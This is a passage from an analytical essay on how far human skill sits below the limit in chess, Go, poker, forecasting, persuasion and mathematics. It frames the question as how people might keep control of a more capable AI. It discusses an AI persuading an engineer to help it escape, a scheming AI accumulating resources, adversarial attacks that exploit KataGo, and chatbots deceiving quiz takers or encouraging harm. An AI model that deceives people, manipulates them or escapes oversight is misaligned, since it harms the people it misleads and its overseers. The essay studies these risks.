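This bears on the earlier question of whether power is more like a sum or a product of traits. In chess it behaves like a sum over a wide range, because extra skill can make up for missing pieces. At the extreme it behaves like a product, because a player with no pieces can't win, however skilled. How much extra material a player needs to win also depends on the player. A grandmaster with time to think can win with an extra rook, but a club player in a blitz game would usually lose even with an extra queen.

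### How far does this apply outside chess?

Chess refutes one argument for the ceiling claim, that experts who have worked on something for centuries must be near the limit. It also gives a reason to distrust agreement among experts. Capablanca took frequent draws between masters as a sign that they were close to perfect, but the draws were also a sign that the masters had similar weaknesses. If the best people in another field all get similar results, either explanation could be right.

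Other tasks may have less headroom than chess. Chess suits computers unusually well because the rules are exact, both players can see the whole position, and an engine can play millions of practice games and learn each result at once. A doctor may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked, and a general can't replay a war. People also evolved to read faces and form alliances, but not to play chess, so they may be closer to the limit in politics than in chess. And in tasks where luck decides most of the outcome, a perfect player would win less often.

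In one respect, a starting handicap in material matters less outside chess. Leela can't get its missing rook back or take control of Black's pieces, but an AI system that started with no money could earn some, and people might give it more responsibility because it was useful. On the other hand, people dealing with an AI can sometimes unplug it or change the rules halfway through, which a chess player can't do to an opponent.

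Unlike the chess players, people facing a dangerous AI could also use other AI systems against it, which is roughly what LeCun expects them to do. The organisers in Jerusalem ruled out cheating, and Kaufman refused the prize to anyone he suspected of using an engine, because a player with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would win easily. To get similar help against a dangerous AI, people would need systems that were nearly as capable and that they could trust.

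The difference between blitz and classical games may be the most useful result for anyone who wants to stay in control of a more capable system. Extra time was worth about 600 rating points to people with an extra rook, which is as much as they would have gained from several more points of material. But they knew from the first move that they were in a contest, what the opponent was trying to do, and exactly how far ahead they were. Someone who had to work these things out first would have used some of the extra time before making a move.

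## What do Go and other games add?

Go players were estimating how far they were from perfect play long before computers played well. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and among amateurs one rank of difference is worth about one stone. Professionals could therefore ask how many extra stones they would need against God, meaning a player who never made a mistake.

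A forum post by BobMyers (2005), *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, quotes a book in which the Go programmer Bruce Wilcox says that most estimates put God about three ranks above the top professionals. One professional reportedly would not bet his life on a game against God with fewer than four handicap stones.

BobMyers estimated the number by supposing that professionals who review a game find a clear win for the loser half the time. A player who found those wins during the game would beat an otherwise equal opponent 75% of the time instead of 50%, which BobMyers took to be worth about 1.5 stones. He then guessed that God's advantage was three times as large, or 4.5 stones. Another player objected that the winner could usually have improved too, so finding the loser's mistakes doesn't show who would have won.

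### Two stones against KataGo

The best test so far took place in Seoul in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program, with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin won two games to one. In the game he lost, his estimated chance of winning had passed 99% before he made a mistake in one corner, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

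Two stones amount to roughly one extra move at the start, as Lantz, in *go lives*, explains. AI analysis valued this head start at about 18.5 points. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves, so KataGo had recovered 14 points while Shin made 145 moves:

14 / 145 ≈ 0.1 points per move

In the third game, which he won by 11.5 points, he lost only about 0.06 points per move relative to KataGo. Errors this small would be hard to notice individually, but over a whole game they add up to more than the usual margin between two professionals.

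The conditions helped Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. He had also studied the program for months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he played more than 50 moves of a standard sequence without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Afterwards he said he still wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

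Shin told Kyunghyang Shinmun (*알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*) that before the organisers invited him, he had never lost to KataGo in practice with a three-stone handicap and had never won with two. That puts the best human between two and three stones behind the best program. The gap looks small beside the human range, since a complete beginner is nearly 40 ranks behind a top professional, but it is enough to make games without a handicap hopeless. Shin told Seoul Shinmun (*AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026) that nobody could win such a game against AI even if all of humanity made it a goal.

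The old guess of three stones therefore holds up fairly well, much better than Capablanca's belief that chess masters were close to perfection. The guess may still be too low, because KataGo isn't perfect and today's professionals are stronger than the ones who made it.

### Would a trickster give more stones?

KataGo plays as if its opponent were another strong program. Shin thought this was a weakness, because KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. A program that set traps for people could probably give larger handicaps, as Leela does in chess. Uberdude (2019), in *3 stones handicap against AI*, predicted that such a program would give professionals more stones than a perfect player could, perhaps six instead of four.

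GreenSpot, a program that played seven professionals in Seoul in April 2026, may be an early example. The organisers changed the handicap by one stone after each game. A forum thread, *Code Name* (2026), lists the results:

| Handicap | Games | Won by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stones | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 stones | 1 | 1 |
| 5 stones | 3 | 1 |
| 6 stones | 2 | 2 |

These players were much weaker than Shin. Code Name: BlueSpot's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026), the organisers' announcement, limited entry to players ranked 313th to 446th in the world. They also had only five minutes each, then 30 seconds a move. In another forum thread, *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, one player thought GreenSpot was playing trick moves, but also found mistakes in the five-stone losses that a professional should not make. Seven fast games are not enough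 to tell how much of the result came from the program's skill and how much from its opponents' mistakes.

Stronger professionals had earlier struggled with two stones. In January 2019, Aju News reported that the Korean program HanDol had beaten five leading players, including Shin, in even games. That December, Lee Sedol played HanDol twice with two stones, winning one game and losing the other.

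### Learning without human games

Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory before AlphaGo beat him in 2016. AlphaGo's developers began with human knowledge, training one neural network to predict the moves in about 160,000 games between strong human players. They then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network learned to estimate who was winning. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to pick promising moves, looked ahead at where they led, and used the second to help judge the resulting positions.

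AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in Nature in 2017, started with only the rules of Go and played its first moves at random. Searching ahead before each move gave it slightly better choices than its network would have made alone. The network then learned to predict those choices and the winner of each game, and repeating this made both the network and the search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

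DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. It predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some in favour of others. Programs also showed that some traditional advice was wrong. For example, teachers used to discourage players from invading a corner at the very start of the game, but programs do it often and professionals now do too.

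So human players had learned a lot about playing Go well, but had settled on some habits that were not the best. A lack of games can't fully explain this, because the world's tens of millions of Go players have surely played far more games between them than AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. But no person can learn from all those games, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from every game it played.

Chollet could fairly point out that Lee learned far more from each game. But machines have since become more efficient. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that KataGo, starting from scratch, took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors to match a program that Facebook had trained on thousands. KataGo used about a fiftieth of the computation.

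### How much did people improve?

Professional Go players have improved since AlphaGo. If the top professionals had been close to the limit of the human brain, learning from AI would not have helped them much. Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, told the Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled against KataGo even with a three-stone handicap.

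Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the change. They used a strong program to compare more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves the program preferred. If the program's move would have left the player with a 55% chance of winning and the actual move left 52%, the player had lost three percentage points. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these moves became associated with better play.

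*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found a similar result using about 750,000 moves by professional players from before and after the first public release of a strong Go program.

Both studies score players by a program's evaluation of their moves, so memorising the moves it rates highest raises the score whether or not the player understands them. Shin Jin-seo says top professionals know most of these moves by heart, but that nobody can memorise the middle of the game. His result against KataGo is better evidence of real improvement, because he had to keep finding good moves long after the memorised sequences ended.

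Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether chess experts could learn ideas that only a machine had discovered. They searched AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, for internal patterns that affected its choice of moves. They kept those that another program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. After four top grandmasters had tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas and studied AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions of the same kind.

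With four people and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice with unusual puzzles. But it fits the evidence from Go. The best players had room to improve with the brains they already had, so the level they had reached through human teaching was not a biological limit. This partly supports Deutsch, since people could learn some of the machine's knowledge once somebody had extracted it. It does not show that they could learn all of it, or use it fast enough to win.

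### Strange moves that beat KataGo

A program can be far better than any professional in normal games and still lose to an amateur. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

Its main trick is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then slowly surround the ring from outside. A competent human player would see the danger in time, but KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, often until it can't be saved, and then loses a huge number of stones at once. Kellin Pelrine, a researcher and strong amateur player, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Imagination*.

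KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, one that trained attackers and defenders against each other over many rounds and one that used a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically against it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

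"Superhuman" usually means that a program beats the best people in normal games. KataGo meets that standard, but a program can do so and still have serious weaknesses. Regan's much stricter definition of a top-class chess player requires an expected score of at least 25% against every possible opponent, and the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked clearly failed it. Its defeats also show that play can improve beyond KataGo's level as well as beyond people's, since a perfect player would never lose a winning position.

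The result offers only limited encouragement to people hoping to resist a more capable AI. Pelrine played his games without a computer's help, but the researchers found the trick by having another program practise against KataGo. They could do this because anyone can download KataGo and play it as often as they like.

### Games with less room

Checkers is the best case for the ceiling claim. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, lost only a handful of serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses came in a 1992 match with the program Chinook, which Tinsley still won four games to two, with 33 draws. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led Chinook's development, and his colleagues announced that they had solved checkers after 18 years of computation. They proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Tinsley could hardly have lost less often, although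 a perfect player might have won more games by setting opponents harder problems.

Poker has a different kind of limit because players can't see each other's cards. The best they can do without knowing an opponent's habits is to play an equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can beat on average. Suppose that a player bets an amount equal to the pot, and that the opponent can only call the bet or fold. If a fraction b of such bets are bluffs, the opponent who calls wins two pots' worth of chips when the bet is a bluff and loses one when it isn't. Calling breaks even when

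2b = 1 − b, so b = 1/3

A player who bluffs more often than this loses money to opponents who always call, and one who bluffs less often lets opponents save money by folding. Real hands involve many such decisions, and people are bad at acting randomly in exact proportions. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a nearly perfect strategy for one simple form of two-player poker. Even an opponent who knew the whole strategy could win less than a thousandth of the standard bet per hand.

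Luck makes it hard to see how much better than humans a player could be. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker by about 5 standard bets per 100 hands. If luck typically shifts a player's result over 100 hands by 100 standard bets (one standard deviation), a player with that advantage will be ahead after 100 hands only about 52% of the time. Somebody who watched one evening of poker might therefore conclude that Pluribus was no better than its opponents. The chance of being ahead rises to 69% after 10,000 hands and 98% after 160,000.

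| Game | Possible positions | Perfect play | Room above the best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | about 5,500 | a draw | none |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | a draw, proved in 2007 | very little above Tinsley |
| Two-player poker | 3 × 10^14 decision points in the simple form | nearly exact strategy for that form | clear over many thousands of hands, hard to see in one evening |
| Chess | about 5 × 10^44 | unknown, probably a draw | at least several hundred Elo points |
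| Go | about 2 × 10^170 | unknown | at least two stones |

### What predicts the room?

Among the four games without hidden cards, the ones with more positions leave more room to play better than the best people. But size alone can't be the reason, because a large game leaves room for improvement only if people can't play it perfectly by following a short rule. In one version of Nim, players take turns removing as many counters as they like from one of two heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With a million counters in each heap there are about 10^12 positions, yet a child can play perfectly by making the heaps equal whenever possible.

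A game's length matters because small errors accumulate, as they did for Shin at a tenth of a point per move. How much they matter depends on how positions translate into results in that game. In checkers and chess, a slightly worse position is often still a draw, so small mistakes may not change the result. Go games without a handicap normally include a half-point in the scoring to rule out ties, so a player who finishes half a point behind loses.

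Hidden information gives people more ways to make mistakes, such as bluffing too often. Poker can therefore leave considerable room to improve on human play, even though its simple form has fewer decision points than checkers has positions. Chance limits how likely the best player is to win any one game, but a small advantage can still add up to a lot over many games.

### Are board games a fair sample?

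People choose which games to play, and this biases the sample towards games with room for improvement. Adults give up tic-tac-toe because they can already play it perfectly. Chess and Go have stayed popular for centuries partly because nobody has mastered them. Many ordinary tasks, which have no world championships, are more like tic-tac-toe.

Go suits machines for the same reasons chess does, and Code Name: BlueSpot argues that most problems people want AI to solve are more ambiguous. But fixed rules also limit what a player can do with extra ability. However strong KataGo becomes, it can only place one stone at a time on an empty point, whereas an engineer can invent a new material and a company can enter a new market. Such tasks may leave more room for improvement because part of the skill is finding options that nobody had considered.

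The board game Diplomacy is somewhat closer to these tasks. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises they may break, and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against people and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. It had to write messages that persuaded people to cooperate. Self-play alone could not teach it this, because programs that only practise with each other can develop conventions that people don't share. The best way to play and the best possible result also depend on the other players, since a plan that works with trusting allies can fail with suspicious ones.

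## In which real tasks are skilled people already near the limit?

The best human players are far from the limit in chess and Go, but few jobs are much like these games. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines win at chess because they are fast, and that speed matters little in most real work. They also argue that chance limits how well anyone can do in many tasks, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

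Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have some simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, so they are not claiming a ceiling on everything. But a machine without money or soldiers would need forecasting and persuasion more than most other abilities, so a ceiling on those two would be more reassuring than a ceiling on chess.

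### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the outcome is partly random or the data are missing. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

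If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% averages a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and nobody can do better. One who says 65% averages 0.2125. The extra 0.0025 is the forecaster's own error, but luck moves the scores so much that it would take more than 1,300 such questions for the difference between the two forecasters to reach twice its standard error.

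The 0.21 is only irreducible for someone who can't learn more about the events, though. Suppose half of them really have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. A forecaster who can't tell which is which should say 70% every time and will score 0.21. One who can tell will score

0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) separate errors that more knowledge could remove from pure randomness. According to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, they argue that in open, changing systems nobody can know whether predictions could improve unless the predictions are already perfect. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that people are near the limit at forecasting elections. They can only predict it, as they have done, and wait for someone to prove it wrong.

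### Chaos and the weather

The best-understood limit on prediction is in weather forecasting. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation using a number he had rounded from 0.506127 to 0.506, and the simulated weather soon looked completely different from the original run. Systems like this are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until they make the forecast useless.

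Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once its initial error has grown a thousandfold. It will then last for

2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days

Measuring the starting weather ten times as accurately would extend useful forecasts by less than a week. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this estimate implies, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so each further improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says weather forecasts become random about 15 days out.

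AI has improved forecasts inside that window. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which took less than a minute to make a forecast on one machine, beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers checked, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. A later model, GenCast, did the same up to 15 days ahead.

It is less clear whether AI could extend the limit itself. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions they gave GraphCast, which cut its error at ten days by 86% and produced forecasts with some skill beyond 30 days. But they worked out the adjustments using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster can't do. Other researchers had found that an AI weather model did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so these models may be less chaotic than the atmosphere. In practice, the limit is still about two weeks.

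People who forecast the weather without instruments or computers are nowhere near this limit. An experienced sailor can usefully predict tomorrow's weather by reading the sky, but computer forecasts are still useful for next week.

### AI against superforecasters

Superforecasters set the human standard for predicting world affairs. They were the most accurate people in large forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. So the regular forecasters were far from the limit, though the result doesn't show how close the superforecasters were.

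Until recently, AI was clearly worse at forecasting than the best people. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 questions and found that they seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected in February that AI models would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

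Specialised systems have improved faster than that. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, answers the same questions as a team of Pros. The scores for 2024 and 2025 below come from *AI Forecasting in 2026*, and the latest from Metaculus's own analysis. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
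|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

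On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. It was the first AI to do so, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the questions all resolve within about four months.

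The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

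Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, worked mostly alone and updated their predictions little, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

Another problem with the market questions is that everyone saw the market's price before answering. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that someone who copied the price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68 with the price and about 52 without it. Answering 50% every time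 would score 50.

Similar scores from people and machines might therefore mean that both are close to the limit, or that both started from the same price and changed it only a little. The draws between chess masters in the 1920s were ambiguous in the same way.

Scott Alexander concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November, that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Matching the best people is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI would not get meaningfully ahead. But if people are near the limit, AI should now more or less stop improving at forecasting, and the next year or two of tournaments will show whether it does.

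### How much room is left above them?

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasting may well stop improving. In that study, markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on cinema takings.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a bad guide because leagues deliberately make results uncertain, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams even. In the football data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than uninformed guessing. The Metaculus Pros beat uninformed guessing by 0.13 on questions that were mostly about geopolitics.

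Alexander then makes three estimates of the limit, which he admits are rough. One assumes that forecasters are about as far from perfection as chess champions. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate. He still thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best people.

A move from 50% to 54% is bigger than it sounds. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster looks at many events that the market puts at 50%, and says 64% for half of them and 36% for the rest. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first half, so the forecaster's average on them is

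0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 54%

Being able to split apparent coin tosses into 64% and 36% chances would be very useful to a government or an investor.

Good forecasters probably have more room to improve in some subjects than in others, and they have done badly on AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. One miss could be bad luck, but forecasters have underestimated AI every year, which suggests a mistake that a better forecaster would avoid.

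### Persuasion

The self-interest condition matters in the prediction about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that many tests ask people to change their minds when they have nothing to lose by it, or to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Success on such tests is weak evidence that an AI could talk an engineer into helping it escape.

The same complaint applies to most of the large experiments since then. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. The version tuned most heavily for persuasion moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The version that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters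 about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the estimated effect of video adverts in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

These effects are large for politics, but neither result compares AI with a skilled person having the same conversation. Two smaller experiments compared AI with people. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites one in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive of the two in 64% of the debates that were not ties. Without those details, it did about as well as a person.

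Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) got closer to testing self-interest. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz, while a persuader tried to steer them towards particular answers, some of them wrong. People chose the persuader's answer about 8 percentage points more often when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it was a human, who earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude was also better at persuading people to give wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

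The amounts were small, and the persuaders were ordinary members of the public, not con artists. The quiz takers also didn't know they were acting against their own interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor could say they were deceived about the facts rather than persuaded to make a sacrifice. The difference may not matter much in practice, since fraud also works by deceiving people about the facts, and an AI that can pay people doesn't need them to make a sacrifice.

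The reply also lists suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot had encouraged him. These cases are disturbing, but people have long talked each other into terrible things, in cults for example. The cases can't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a person would have been less persuasive.

There is some evidence of diminishing returns from more computation. In Hackenburg's experiment, a model trained with ten times as much computation was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade helped much more, so size alone is a poor guide to how persuasive a model can be. The prediction about self-interest is still largely untested, but the idea that ordinary people are near the limit of persuasion already looks wrong.

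### Does more intelligence help with long-range plans?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think the limit matters most for long-range planning. They start from the fact that forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead, until the most sophisticated method does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence therefore helps most in the middle range, where the answer is neither obvious nor unknowable.

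They conclude that an AI engineer would be worth far more than an AI chief executive. A bridge design can be tested before the bridge is built, but the only way to check a ten-year company strategy is to follow it. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. People facing a scheming AI would be in the same position as the human-led company, with plenty of AI tools of their own.

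As evidence, they cite Swedish army tests in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and members of parliament 0.7. If leadership depended on processing information, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But such averages are weak evidence that intelligence matters little, as the earlier model with three equally important traits showed.

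The point about prediction is stronger, but planning well doesn't require predicting far. A sailor crossing an ocean can't know the wind three weeks ahead, but she can change course every day, and a better sailor will still usually arrive first. Money, allies and computing power are also useful in almost any future, so an agent can collect them without knowing which future is coming. One reader of the essay added that scientists make long-range plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton worked out how one might prove the Poincaré conjecture about two decades before Grigori Perelman proved it.

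Barak and Edelman's argument works best against the fear that an AI will carry out an intricate secret plan over many years exactly as intended. Such a plan would probably fail whether an AI or a person made it, but an AI that kept making slightly better decisions than its rivals would not need one.

### Lunch, jokes and contact with reality

Noah Smith conjectures that AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing lunch. This is plausible because a menu is short and most of the dishes are fine, so even a perfect choice would be only slightly better than a sensible one.

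But some everyday judgements still have room for improvement. Michael Yeomans and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict which jokes somebody else would find funny. A simple algorithm that compared people's ratings did better than strangers, and even better than friends and spouses. The margin was small, perhaps because taste in jokes is hard for anyone to predict.

Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes on Noahpinion, has a more general explanation for why AI's progress feels "incremental" to him. He argues that people know relatively few facts and use reasoning to fill in the gaps. This works very well in mathematics and programming, which are regular and let people check their answers. Most of the world is less orderly, so even a better reasoner has to find new facts. "The limit is contact with reality", he writes. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes a similar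 argument by the law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks AI will struggle to predict complex systems because it will lack data, as central planners did.

Sosin is right that thinking can't replace evidence, but how much one learns from evidence depends on what one decides to look at. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player who halves the possibilities each time can find one object among

2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

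while a player who guesses objects one by one can rule out only 20. Both have had exactly the same amount of contact with reality. A scientist who chooses better experiments has a similar advantage, though real experiments rarely split the possibilities so neatly.

A lot of available evidence also goes unread. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He used to think that human judgement would keep people ahead of AI, but now suspects that forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time to look things up.

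### Cheap forecasts and small edges

AI forecasts are already far faster and cheaper than the best people's, even if they never become much more accurate. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. The low cost also makes it practical to study how ten yes-or-no events might combine to affect the economy, which requires 2^10 = 1,024 separate forecasts, more than anyone would ask a team of people to make. AI was noticeably worse at such conditional questions a year or so ago, and experts who spoke to Alexander think it is still behind the top superforecasters.

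Small improvements in accuracy can also matter a great deal when people compete. Suppose a market offers even odds on events that really have a 55% chance, and that one bettor knows this. The market's error costs it only 0.0025 in Brier score, the same tiny amount as in the earlier example. If the bettor stakes 10% of her money each time, then after 1,000 separate bets she will typically have won 550 and lost 450, and her money will have grown by a factor of

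1.1^550 × 0.9^450 ≈ 150

AI forecasters are already making money in real markets, despite fees and limits on how much anyone can bet. FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a large prediction market, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder whose system was beating the stock market by 25%. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably played a part. Profits like these will shrink as more bettors use AI.

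## What do AI results in mathematics and science show?

Mathematics is a cleaner test of the ceiling claim than forecasting, because luck can't make an invalid proof valid. Some of the most capable people in history worked on the same few famous problems, and AI helped settle several of those problems in 2026.

Many of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People still have to read the theorem's statement, because Lean can't check whether it is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

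### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that move points using polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x²y. One such rule sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another reverses it by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or squashes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule reverses the first.

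This is easy to prove for a single number x, because the determinant is then the slope. A polynomial with constant slope a has the form ax + b, which one can reverse by subtracting b and dividing by a. The rule x² cannot be reversed, because it sends both 1 and −1 to 1, but it is not a counterexample because its slope is not constant.

Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Eminent mathematicians announced proofs that contained subtle errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a three-dimensional counterexample, short enough to fit in one social media post, that he had found with Claude Fable 5. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that a proof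 checker confirmed it within a day. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was not surprised. He said there are a lot of polynomials, and it's "hard for people to check them all, but it's not hard for machines" (quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*).

No machine could check them all, though. The counterexample has degree 7, and a polynomial of up to that degree in three variables has 120 possible terms. A rule needs three such polynomials, so it has 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be

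3^360 ≈ 6 × 10^171

rules to try. Something must have narrowed the search enormously, whether it was the model's intuition or existing theory about what a counterexample would have to look like.

### The invariant subspace problem

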